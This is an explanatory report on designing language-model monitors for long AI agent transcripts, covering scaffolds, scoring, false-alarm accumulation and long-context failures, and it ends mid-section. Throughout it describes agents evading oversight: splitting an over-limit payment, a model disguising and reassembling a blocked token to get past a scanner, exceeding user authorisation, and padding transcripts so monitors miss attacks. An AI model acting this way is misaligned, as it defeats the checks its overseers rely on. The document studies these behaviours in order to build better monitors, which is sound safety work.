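# How to design a language-model monitor for long AI agent transcripts

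## What a monitor reads and how its performance is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it sends commands to tools such as a terminal, browser or mailbox and reads the results until the task is done or its time runs out. A monitor is a language model, usually a separate one, that reads some or all of the record of this work and judges whether the agent misbehaved, for instance by leaking data or working around a rule in its instructions. It is impractical for people to read all these records themselves because agents now run for hundreds of steps, and a single record can exceed 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is longer than most novels.

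*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how monitors at frontier AI companies read the transcripts of agents that staff use internally and how human reviewers then examine the activity the monitors flag.

### The transcript and the verdict

The full ordered record of an agent's run is its trajectory, and the written form of that record is the transcript. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, a benchmark built on agents that do security testing, write a trajectory as

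τ = (u, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (a_N, o_N))

where u is the user's message, a_k is the agent's k-th tool call and o_k is the output of that call. One pair (a_k, o_k) is a step. The transcript from its start up to a given step is a prefix.

Many transcripts also contain the agent's reasoning, the text it writes before acting. Designers disagree about whether to show it to the monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) removes it because written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, can become illegible after training, and may be missing in future models. Caldwell and colleagues remove it from most of their set-ups because a misaligned agent could write reasoning that sways the monitor. Tool outputs could also sway the monitor, since an outsider may have written the web page or email that the agent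 opened.

The monitor usually answers with a short explanation followed by a number, the suspicion score. Storf and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 10, and a score that passes a chosen threshold raises an alarm. They found that this scale clearly beat a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to be rare. The scale also lets an operator change the threshold later without running the monitor again. Any working system needs a rule for when the monitor refuses to answer or gives no valid score, and in those cases they recorded a 5.

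### Why the scaffold is a separate choice

Storf and colleagues define a monitor as a model together with a prompt. That definition is enough when one call can comfortably read the whole transcript. A long transcript also needs a scaffold, the procedure around the monitor that determines what each call reads, what passes from one call to the next, and how the scores combine into one decision. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) includes part of the scaffold in its definition of a monitor, which has a view (the part of the record it reads), a cadence (the points at which it gives a score) and a scoring function.

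The best reason to treat the scaffold as a separate decision comes from experiments that keep the model the same and change what it reads. Caldwell and colleagues gave eight models the same 4,897 tool calls, which five professional penetration testers had labelled as inside or outside the agent's permitted scope. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, caught none of the violations when it was given only a general policy and the call being judged. It caught 79% when it was also given the user's request, and 87% when it was given the earlier tool calls as well.

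Claude Sonnet 4.6's catch rate moved the other way, falling from 81% with the request alone to 43% with the earlier calls included. Some of that drop occurred because Sonnet flagged fewer calls overall (5.6%, down from 14.7%), and a monitor that flags less generally catches less. Caldwell and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, but a 38-point gap is hard to attribute to noise. A designer who chose the context based on GLM-5.2's results would have made a poor choice for Sonnet.

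The prompt matters at least as much. Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma 4 26B the whole prefix and prompted it to judge either the intent of the conversation so far or the agent's current action. They tested both prompts on prompt injection, an attack in which a tool result contains a planted instruction. Judging intent separated harmful from harmless runs no better than chance, while judging the current action separated them almost perfectly. The harmless runs contained the same planted text, which the agent had declined to follow, so a monitor that reacts to suspicious text will flag both groups.

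### One run, two kinds of misbehaviour

Suppose a coding and office agent works for 300 steps of 2,000 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens in all. It fixes software, answers email and pays supplier invoices. Under its instructions, it needs a manager's approval to pay any invoice above $10,000.

In version A of this run, a single command at step 140 sends private customer data to an outside address, and every other step is ordinary work. A monitor that is given the task description can detect this by reading step 140 alone. This is local evidence, meaning misbehaviour that a reader can recognise from one step or a short run of steps.

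In version B the agent has a $12,000 invoice to pay and no approval. It pays $4,000 at each of steps 60, 150 and 240. Each payment is within the limit and would look fine to a monitor that saw it alone. The violation appears only when someone reads the three steps together and adds up the payments. This is spread evidence, with 360,000 tokens between the first payment and the last.

Even the narrowest monitor needs to see the user's instructions as well as the step it is judging. The upload at step 140, for example, might be exactly what the user asked for. In *ScopeJudge*, seven of the eight models caught almost nothing when they weren't shown the request.

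Both kinds occur in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use of a long-running model. After a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them at runtime so that the complete token never appeared as one string. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough, because each action can look acceptable when the sequence is not.

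Test sets differ in the same way. Storf and colleagues generated two collections of artificial trajectories. In the first, the misconduct typically sat in a few tool calls, while in the second it more often ran across several steps. A detection rate from the first collection is therefore weak evidence about version B. Monitors also miss more in long transcripts than in short ones, which makes both versions harder.

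### Recall, false positives and AUC

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of misbehaving trajectories that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that raise one. Neither number means much alone, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reports a result close to that extreme. GPT-5.6 Luna read the raw record of each agent run and judged whether the user needed to be told about something in it. On one benchmark, it flagged 90% of the 50 cases that warranted telling the user and 88% of the 50 that did not.

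Both rates depend on the threshold. Researchers often want a figure that does not, and the usual one is AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(s_bad > s_harmless) + ½ · P(s_bad = s_harmless)

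An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the prompt-injection test above, asking about intent gave an AUC of 0.52, while asking about the action gave 0.985.

AUC can hide poor performance at low false-alarm rates because it averages over every threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. For example, two hypothetical monitors could both have an AUC of 0.90. Monitor P scores 90% of the bad trajectories above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below every harmless one. Monitor Q scores every bad trajectory above 90% of the harmless ones and below the other 10%. If false alarms are allowed on only 1% of harmless trajectories, P catches 90% of the bad ones and Q catches none.

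Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a monitor similar to Monitor Q. It read an agent's internal activations instead of its text, but the arithmetic is the same. The monitor had an AUC of 0.92, yet it caught none of 38 bad cases at the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm budget. The evidence is limited because 38 is below the minimum of 40 cases that Gao had set for the test, and because the AUC covers single attempts while the budget applies to groups of ten attempts at one task. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the AUC alone that the monitor would miss every case at that threshold.

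Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the more useful figure. The designer decides what false-positive rate the reviewers can handle, runs the monitor on harmless trajectories, and sets the threshold so that it flags no more than that share of them. Recall is then the share of bad trajectories flagged at that threshold. Pramod and colleagues report recall this way, with the false-positive rate capped at 10%.

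Coarse scores can keep a monitor from using its full false-positive allowance. If 3% of harmless trajectories score 8 or more and 0.4% score 9 or more, a 1% limit forces the threshold up to 9, and the monitor misses every bad trajectory that scored 8. Sometimes no threshold meets the limit. On prompt injection, the lowest false-positive rate that Pramod and colleagues could reach with the question about intent was 63%. A threshold may also give a different false-positive rate on new data. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds meant for a 10% rate but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set. Estimating a rate of 1% or less precisely takes many harmless trajectories.

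Storf and colleagues use partial AUC, which measures the area under the ROC curve only where the false-positive rate is below 20%. They rescale it so that a perfect monitor scores 1.0 and a random one 0.1. This excludes the least relevant thresholds, but a 20% false-positive rate is still far more than most operators could tolerate.

### When misbehaviour is rare

Suppose a company runs 100,000 trajectories, 10 of which are bad, and its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 8 of the bad trajectories and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged trajectories that are bad, is about 8 in 1,008, or one in 126.

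Better recall would barely help, since a perfect monitor would add only two true alarms to the pile. The false-positive rate is what counts:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 100 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 8 | about 10 | 44% |

The table flatters the monitor, because it keeps recall at 80% throughout, and a stricter threshold normally costs some recall.

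The monitor is still useful, because reviewers now have to find 8 bad trajectories among 1,008 instead of 10 among 100,000, which is hard but possible. But its precision on a benchmark doesn't show what its precision will be in use, because precision depends on the share of bad cases. On a test set that is half bad and half harmless, like the one Storf and colleagues use, the same monitor would have a precision of almost 99%. Caldwell and colleagues kept violations at their natural rate in their tasks, 7.7% of calls, and half of GLM-5.2's alarms were correct when it was given the request and earlier calls. With the same error rates and one violation in 10,000 calls, about one alarm in 800 would be correct. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall, also changes with the share of bad cases, so Pramod and colleagues leave it out.

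A monitor's alarms also have to reach a human reviewer. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a reviewer. If a monitor flagged 8 of 10 attacks and a later filter wrongly dismissed a quarter of those alarms, only 6 attacks would reach a reviewer, but the monitor's published recall would still be 80%.

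### What the designer has to settle

A designer can have each call read one step, all 600,000 tokens, or something in between. A call that reads only the instructions and step 140 can catch the leak in version A, but no call that reads only the instructions and one step can catch the payments in version B.

When each call reads only part of the transcript, the designer has to decide what to pass to the next call. If nothing is passed on, the call that reads step 150 has no record of the payment at step 60. Passing on everything means rereading the earlier steps in every call, which takes more compute. A short note of the payments made so far would be enough for version B, but only if the designer had thought to include payments.

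A monitor that scores a trajectory many times needs a rule for turning those scores into one decision. A natural rule is to raise an alarm if any score passes the threshold, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with the number of checks. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the errors are independent, n checks on a harmless trajectory produce at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Gao's example, ten checks at a 5% rate give a 40% chance of a false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces this probability a little. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a nominal 5% rate per call would have flagged about 69% of episodes if the flags were independent, but it flagged 59%.

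Monitors also differ in when they must give a verdict. Caldwell and colleagues distinguish judging a finished trajectory from gating, in which the monitor judges each call before it runs. A verdict on a finished trajectory can inform an investigation but comes too late to prevent anything. OpenAI's monitor falls between the two. It follows the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user.

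A monitor can also flag a transcript too early. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the harmful goal. On attacks in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, a monitor that read the full transcript up to each point flagged 96% of the bad trajectories. At its best threshold, however, its first flag fell inside that window in only 17% of them. Nearly all the shortfall came from early flags, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. One model generated all the trajectories, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

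In version A, the monitor can prevent the harm only if it gives its verdict before the command at step 140 runs. In version B, the payments don't total more than $10,000 until step 240, so to stop that last payment, the monitor must be able to see the payments from steps 60 and 150 when it judges step 240.

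## Scoring each action separately

The simplest scaffold sends each action to the monitor separately, either before or just after the agent executes it, and the monitor returns a suspicion score. The trajectory's score is the highest score among its actions, so a single action above the threshold raises an alarm. If the monitor scores actions before they run, the alarm can also stop the flagged action.

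*ToolSafe* (2026), which includes a benchmark for checks of this kind, writes the judgement at step t as

y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)

where a_t is the action the agent wants to take, H_t is the list of steps before it, u is the user's request and T describes the available tools. Designs differ mainly in how much of H_t they include. An action-only monitor gets none of it, a short-window monitor gets the last few steps, and a full-prefix monitor gets everything back to the start. Even a full-prefix monitor gives its verdict on a single action. The monitor prompt in *StepSafe* (2026), for example, tells the model to judge only the proposed action and to use messages, earlier actions and tool results as context.

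### What a narrow view catches

In version A of the example, the agent sends customer data to an outside address at step 140. An action-only monitor that also has the user's instructions can detect that the user didn't ask for this, and might score it 9 out of 10. The other 299 steps score 1 or 2, and the trajectory gets a 9. A short window of preceding steps helps if the agent packed the data into a blandly named file at step 138, because the upload command alone wouldn't show what the file contained.

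In version B, the action-only monitor reads three payments of $4,000, each under the $10,000 limit. It might score each one 2, so the highest score would be 2 and no alarm would follow. A ten-step window doesn't help, because the call that scores step 240 goes back only to step 230. A 90-step window would include the payment at step 150, but the two payments total $8,000, which is still within the limit. The window must reach back 180 steps to include all three payments in one call. A full-prefix monitor has all three at step 240, but it has to reread the transcript at every step and still has to connect three short entries in 480,000 tokens.

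Anthropic uses a monitor of this kind in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the user's project skip the check. The monitor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks most other actions before they are carried out, including shell commands and web requests. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. When Anthropic put the prose and tool results back, the monitor got worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the verdict.

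The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as the user's consent. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting its history. So even when a single command does all the harm, the monitor may need evidence from elsewhere to determine whether the command is allowed.

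Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a planted command is close to the clearest possible case of local evidence. The result is encouraging for version A, but a designer can learn very little from it about version B.

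### How false alarms add up

As the previous section explained, false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks a trajectory many times. If it wrongly flags each harmless step with probability a and its errors are independent, the false-positive rate for a trajectory of n steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 0.1% and 300 steps, this comes to about 26%. To keep the rate at 1% for the whole trajectory, the designer has to solve the formula for a:

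a = 1 − 0.99^(1/300) ≈ 0.0034%

That is one false alarm in about 30,000 harmless steps.

| False-positive rate per step | 30 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 70% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.0034% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, 70% of harmless runs with 300 checked calls would contain at least one false alarm, and such runs would average 1.2. This is tolerable in Claude Code because each false alarm leads to only about one retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same monitor would be unusable if every alarm sent a 600,000-token transcript to a human reviewer.

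Real errors are rarely independent, because a task that causes one false positive tends to cause more. Whatever the correlation, the trajectory's false-positive rate cannot exceed n × a, which is 30% in the example with a = 0.1%. If the monitor flags either every step of a harmless trajectory or none of them, the rate is a. Most real monitors fall between these two values.

Suppose that 5% of tasks involve security administration, and that the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the steps in those tasks and none elsewhere. The average false-alarm rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 5% of harmless trajectories raise an alarm, rather than 26%. All of these false alarms come from security tasks, and nearly every 300-step security task raises one, so reviewers will probably learn to ignore alarms from the work where a real one would be most serious.

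Accumulation can also make recall look better than it is. In version A, 299 of the 300 steps are harmless, and at a = 0.1% there is a 26% chance that the monitor flags at least one of them. A benchmark that only records whether the trajectory raised an alarm would count that as a detection even if the monitor missed the upload. Accumulation can produce real detections too. If an agent makes five separate attempts at something forbidden and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one.

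*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested stepwise judging on physics solutions rather than agent transcripts. Eight models looked for errors in 237 step-numbered solutions to hard problems. In one condition, each model judged every step in turn, seeing only the steps up to that point, and a solution was flagged if the model found an error in any step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%. DeepSeek also located the first error exactly in only 28% of the flawed solutions.

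The same models missed 38% of the flawed solutions on average when they read each solution in one pass, and 42% when they judged it step by step. The averages imply a false-positive rate of roughly 35% for both methods, so false alarms accumulated mainly in the weaker models. Stepwise judging also hid the later steps from the monitor, so the comparison is an imperfect test of accumulation. The physics solutions were also much shorter than agent transcripts.

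### Setting the threshold on whole trajectories

A designer doesn't need to estimate a at all. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, raise an alarm at the first step whose score passes a threshold, and they choose that threshold using complete sequences. In this report's terms, the designer runs the monitor over every step of m harmless trajectories and records the highest score in each. The threshold is then the lowest one that satisfies

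(k + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of those trajectories that raise an alarm and ε is the false-positive rate the operator will accept. For ε = 1%, the designer needs at least 99 harmless trajectories, none of which may raise an alarm. With 999, nine may.

Because the method counts whole runs, correlated errors between steps don't invalidate its guarantee. It assumes that future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If agents start taking twice as many steps, each run gives the monitor more chances to err, and the 1% guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues test a stricter version that holds with a chosen level of confidence, but it sets a more conservative threshold and usually needs more data.

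*E-valuator* (2025) controls the same error with a sequential test, which updates a running measure of evidence after every score and raises an alarm when that measure passes a limit. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematical solutions, the sequential test detected more wrong answers than the single threshold but detected them much later. A late alarm may be acceptable for an investigation, but it is a serious drawback when the monitor is supposed to stop an action.

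*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that updates a risk score after each step of an agent's run. With the threshold set to flag a nominal 10% of successful runs at least once, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. However, these runs failed at their tasks, and most task failures involve no misconduct. The monitor is also a small trained network rather than a language model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged a sample of the same partial transcripts without training for the task, was far worse at predicting failure within the next three steps.

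### Misbehaviour that no single action shows

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help with version B if every score is low. OpenAI ran into this problem with the long-running internal model described in the previous section. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI explains that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it.

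OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. The new trajectory monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. Users can resume a session that the monitor pauses by mistake. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low-severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI had changed several safeguards at once, so the test can't show how much the wider view contributed.

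*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a more controlled test on 50 agent tasks in which a harmful aim emerges only from a series of subtasks that each look harmless. The best monitors distinguished malicious from benign sequences with up to 86% accuracy. Accuracy dropped drastically when the sequence also included unrelated harmless subtasks. Long runs normally include many such steps. In version B, 297 other steps surround the three payments. Neither basic prompt changes nor ensembles of monitors reliably helped, and more capable models were not consistently better monitors.

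Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues continued this work in *Monitoring decomposition attacks with lightweight sequential monitors* (2026), whose dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,639 entries. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) includes results for several models on the 700 test entries. GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the small open model Qwen3-8B and 0.84 for the newer GPT-5.4. So general ability was again a poor guide to how well a model monitors.

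Guards built for single steps have the same weakness. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a model to check each tool call in context before it runs. In its error analysis, risks that spread over several steps account for 17.5% of the unsafe cases the guard missed, and prompt injections that depend on context account for another 16.4%.

If a monitor has to prevent harm, when it detects a problem matters as much as whether it does. StepSafe gives a monitor credit only if it intervenes at or before the harmful step. *PreAct-Bench* sets a harder task. It cuts off each trajectory before the first openly unethical action, so the monitor has to predict the harm from the preparation alone. Its 1,000 synthetic trajectories are each 5 to 10 steps long and come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical.

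With all the preparatory steps visible, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.82 and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.84. Human annotators reached 0.91 on a sample, although that figure excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. Since half the trajectories are bad, a monitor that flags everything gets 0.67, and several models scored lower. When Gemma saw only the first 40% of the preparatory steps, its average fell to 0.26. GPT-4o improved from 0.61 with all the steps to 0.79 with 40% of them, so more context doesn't help every model.

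Letting the models reason before answering mostly made them worse. Qwen3-30B's average score fell from 0.80 to 0.59, and models in its family often went through the steps one by one, found each acceptable, and never considered the pattern. A monitor can therefore be given the whole prefix and still behave like an action-only monitor. The trajectories are too short for length to explain this.

The designer also has to decide what an alarm on such a prefix should trigger. The first $4,000 payment in version B could be part of a split invoice or an ordinary instalment. Blocking payments at that point would stop a lot of legitimate work, while an instruction to watch later payments to the same supplier would have almost no downside.

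### Fixed rules on a graph of the run

A monitor can find some patterns across steps without a language model. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which builds a graph of a programming agent's run as it happens. Each distinct action or thought is a node, and the edges record their order. LivePlan also lists the phases the agent has passed through, such as finding the bug, editing the code and testing the fix.

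Before the agent executes an action, LivePlan provisionally adds it to the graph and applies a set of fixed rules. It treats an edge back to an earlier node as repetition, repeated loops as a sign that the agent is stuck, and more than seven consecutive steps in one phase as stagnation. If the agent tries to submit its work without testing it, LivePlan blocks the action, up to five times in a row. For milder problems, it only gives advice. A language model writes the advice, but LivePlan calls the model only after a rule has fired and at most once every five steps.

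On the Python problems in SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues, LivePlan raised the share that DeepSeek-V3 solved from 22% to 34%. An adviser model that reviewed the run every five steps, without the rules, raised it to 29%. DeepSeek failed 16 problems it had previously solved when it used the periodic adviser, compared with 2 when it used LivePlan. The rules took a few milliseconds to run, and LivePlan added an average of $0.08 to the cost of each problem across the experiments.

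LivePlan checks for task drift and wasted effort, so these results don't measure how well it would detect deliberate harm. Its rules would also make poor alarms, since they triggered the adviser in 83% to 94% of the SWE-bench Pro runs. They are still useful in LivePlan because an unnecessary trigger usually leads only to a little unneeded advice.

The same technique could still work in a misbehaviour monitor when the designer can state the violation exactly. A rule that adds up the payments on each invoice would block the third payment in version B before it went through, however many steps separated it from the first, and it would raise no alarm on harmless work. But it would miss the upload in version A and any other spread violation that nobody had written a rule for.

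## Reading the whole transcript in one pass

A designer can also give the monitor the complete transcript in one call and ask for one score. In version B of the example, that call contains all three payments and the rule about the limit. The designer doesn't have to decide what to pass from one call to the next, or guess in advance that payments will matter. Each trajectory gets only one score, so false alarms don't accumulate over 300 checks. The monitor also reads only 600,000 tokens, while a full-prefix monitor reads about 90 million over the same run.

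This scaffold gives its verdict only after the run has ended, which is soon enough for the many operators who just want to find out afterwards whether something went wrong. Its weakness is that a model can accept 600,000 tokens and still read them badly.

### The length a model accepts and the length it reads reliably

A model's context window is the longest input it will accept. Its effective context length, the length up to which it works reliably, is often much shorter. The model gives no error message when the input exceeds this effective length. The lesson *why long context fails*, on the course site DeepLearning.AI, warns that attention to detail can slip when only 20% of the window is full. For a million-token window, that would be 200,000 tokens, which the example run reaches at step 100. The 20% figure is a teacher's rule of thumb, and the actual threshold varies by model and task.

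People call this decline context rot. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, traces the phrase to a Hacker News commenter who had noticed the problem in Gemini 2.5 at around 100,000 tokens. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) then measured it in 18 models. It used simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words, so that only the length of the input changed. The models became unevenly less reliable as the input grew.

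Testers usually evaluate a long context window by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking the model about it. Hong and colleagues point out that this mostly checks whether the model can match words in the question to words in the text. Word matching is little help to a monitor, because the question "did the agent do anything harmful?" shares hardly any words with a command that uploads a file. A good score on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that a model can monitor long transcripts. It is more useful to define a monitor's effective context length as the longest transcript length at which recall stays close to its level on short transcripts, at the same false-positive rate.

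Most research on long inputs is about agents doing tasks rather than monitors. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) finds that four leading models, tested on three search benchmarks, gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full. If a monitor gives up in the same way, it will most likely report that nothing was wrong.

However, the number of steps in a task may hurt agents more than the length of the context. In the experiments in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps cut an agent's odds of success by about 36%. Padding the context with extra text lowered success overall, but the odds still fell at about the same rate, 33% per doubling. Compressing the context made the decline steeper, at about 50% per doubling. The paper attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps, each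 of which builds on the last.

A monitor that reads a finished transcript in one call doesn't build on its own earlier mistakes, so this explanation fits it poorly. The explanation may fit better in version B, where the monitor has to keep a running total. We can't determine how monitors behave from results on agents alone.

### The same attack after 800,000 harmless tokens

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) took attacks that a monitor could catch in a short transcript, surrounded them with harmless agent work, and measured how often the monitor still caught them. The attacks stayed the same, so any change in recall had to come from the added text or from the attack's position within it.

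Their easier test took real, harmless Claude Code transcripts and attached a malicious command to one of the agent's shell commands. The added command either sent the user's data to an outside web address or downloaded and ran a script. This test is almost exactly version A, and the malicious command is obvious to anyone who looks at it.

The harder test used transcripts from MonitorBench, a benchmark in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Martin and Roger added harmless Claude Code transcripts before the attack, and sometimes after it as well. The dangerous action is subtle, and the monitor has to work out that it served no legitimate purpose.

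The monitors were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning effort. The prompt resembled the one Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. It listed categories of harm, such as sabotage, deception and weakening security, asked whether the dialogue contained any of them, and then gave the transcript. The transcript was followed by advice to be suspicious but balanced, along with examples of legitimate work that the monitor shouldn't flag.

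The monitor's reply had to begin with "true" or "false", so it could reason first only if its hidden thinking was switched on. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They didn't measure the exact rate, so one model may have been stricter than another. Comparing one model's results at different transcript lengths is therefore safer than comparing two models.

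On the subtle attacks, the three models missed between 2 and 30 times as many when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came first. A monitor whose misses rose 30-fold can have missed at most 3.3% of the attacks in short transcripts, since it can't miss more than 100% of them in long ones. A designer who tested that monitor only on short transcripts would not have seen the problem.

A misaligned agent can also exploit this. If it isn't quite capable enough to evade the monitor early in a session, it can do ordinary work for several hundred thousand tokens and then attack, without hiding the attack any better.

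### Position, reasoning effort and reminders

An attack is hardest to find in the middle of a transcript. When Martin and Roger moved the inserted command through the transcript, recall was lowest there, especially for a monitor without extended thinking. Such a monitor caught just 5% of the firewall attacks when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the attack and 100,000 came after it. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also lost recall, but much less.

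The upload in version A is close to the worst position, with 278,000 tokens before it and 320,000 after it. Version B has one payment at the halfway point and two more that are some distance from either end.

More reasoning usually raised recall, but a higher effort setting didn't always do so. Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger thinking budget it was given, and more effort didn't improve GPT-5.4's recall on the firewall attacks that came after harmless work. A designer should check how many thinking tokens the monitor actually uses before paying for a higher setting.

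Martin and Roger noticed that models could spot the inserted command if the transcript stopped immediately after it. That suggested a cheap remedy, which was to add a reminder after every tool call telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped with the obvious commands. They didn't help with the firewall attacks when 300,000 harmless tokens stood on each side. One possible reading is that a reminder helps a monitor that has stopped looking, while a subtle action also takes judgement that a reminder can't supply. (Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on shorter transcripts didn't solve the problem either.)

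The other remedy is to run the monitor at several points during the trajectory, each time on everything up to that point. The attack is then near the end of at least one input. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks can raise recall for this reason.

In the example, checking every 30 steps would take ten calls. The call at step 150 would read 300,000 tokens, with the upload only 20,000 tokens from the end, whereas a single call on the finished transcript would have 320,000 tokens after the upload. Together, the ten calls would read 3.3 million tokens, 5.5 times as many as the single call. False alarms would also accumulate again, since ten independent checks, each with a 2% false-positive rate, would flag 18% of harmless trajectories. Setting the threshold on whole trajectories would correct this but lose some of the recall gained from the extra checks.

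Frequent checks help less with version B. When the monitor runs at step 240, only the last payment is near the end of the transcript, and the monitor must still connect it to two much earlier payments.

### What a yes-or-no answer can't settle

The monitors in these experiments gave yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show whether a lower threshold would catch the attacks missed in long transcripts. Suppose a monitor using a ten-point scale gave attacks an 8 and harmless work a 2 in short transcripts, but gave attacks a 5 and harmless work a 1 in long ones. A threshold of 6 would miss every attack in the long transcripts, but the designer could fix this by lowering it to 4. If the monitor instead gave both attacks and harmless work a 2 in long transcripts, no threshold would separate them.

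These two cases look identical when the monitor only answers "true" or "false", so it isn't clear how much of the lost recall a designer could recover by asking for a suspicion score and setting the threshold on long transcripts. That experiment would be inexpensive and seems worth running before anyone abandons single-pass reading.

Martin and Roger also tested only attacks that occupy a short stretch of the transcript. They expect attacks spread over the whole context to be even harder to detect. That seems likely, since a monitor that already misses one strong piece of evidence in a long transcript would have to find several weak ones. But this is still a guess, which matters because evidence spread across the transcript is the main reason to read everything in one call.

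The harmless work added to the transcripts came from other sessions. In a real 600,000-token session, it would belong to the same project as the attack, which might hide the attack better or give the monitor useful background. Newer models have replaced all three models tested, so the ratios may well have changed, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on the replacements.

Any such repeat should include the padded transcript without the attack. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading recall can be without that control. Mohammadi injected faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge's apparent recall was 34% to 76%. It couldn't have detected any of these faults, because its input was identical to the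 input from the clean run, and it flagged the same share of the clean runs.

The remedy is to subtract one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = P(flag | run with the fault) − P(flag | same run without it)

The result for those four faults is zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of them and none of 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, and a scripted support desk is far easier to monitor than a 600,000-token coding session. The same calculation is just as useful in an experiment on transcript length. If a monitor flags 60% of long transcripts with an attack and 20% of the same transcripts without it, the attack accounts for only 40 of the 60 percentage points.

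### Some models lose much more than others

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) lengthened transcripts on a very different task. A customer of a service that holds many customers' data asks the assistant for a stored detail, such as a delivery address. The assistant states a value, and the monitor must decide whether it came from another customer's records.

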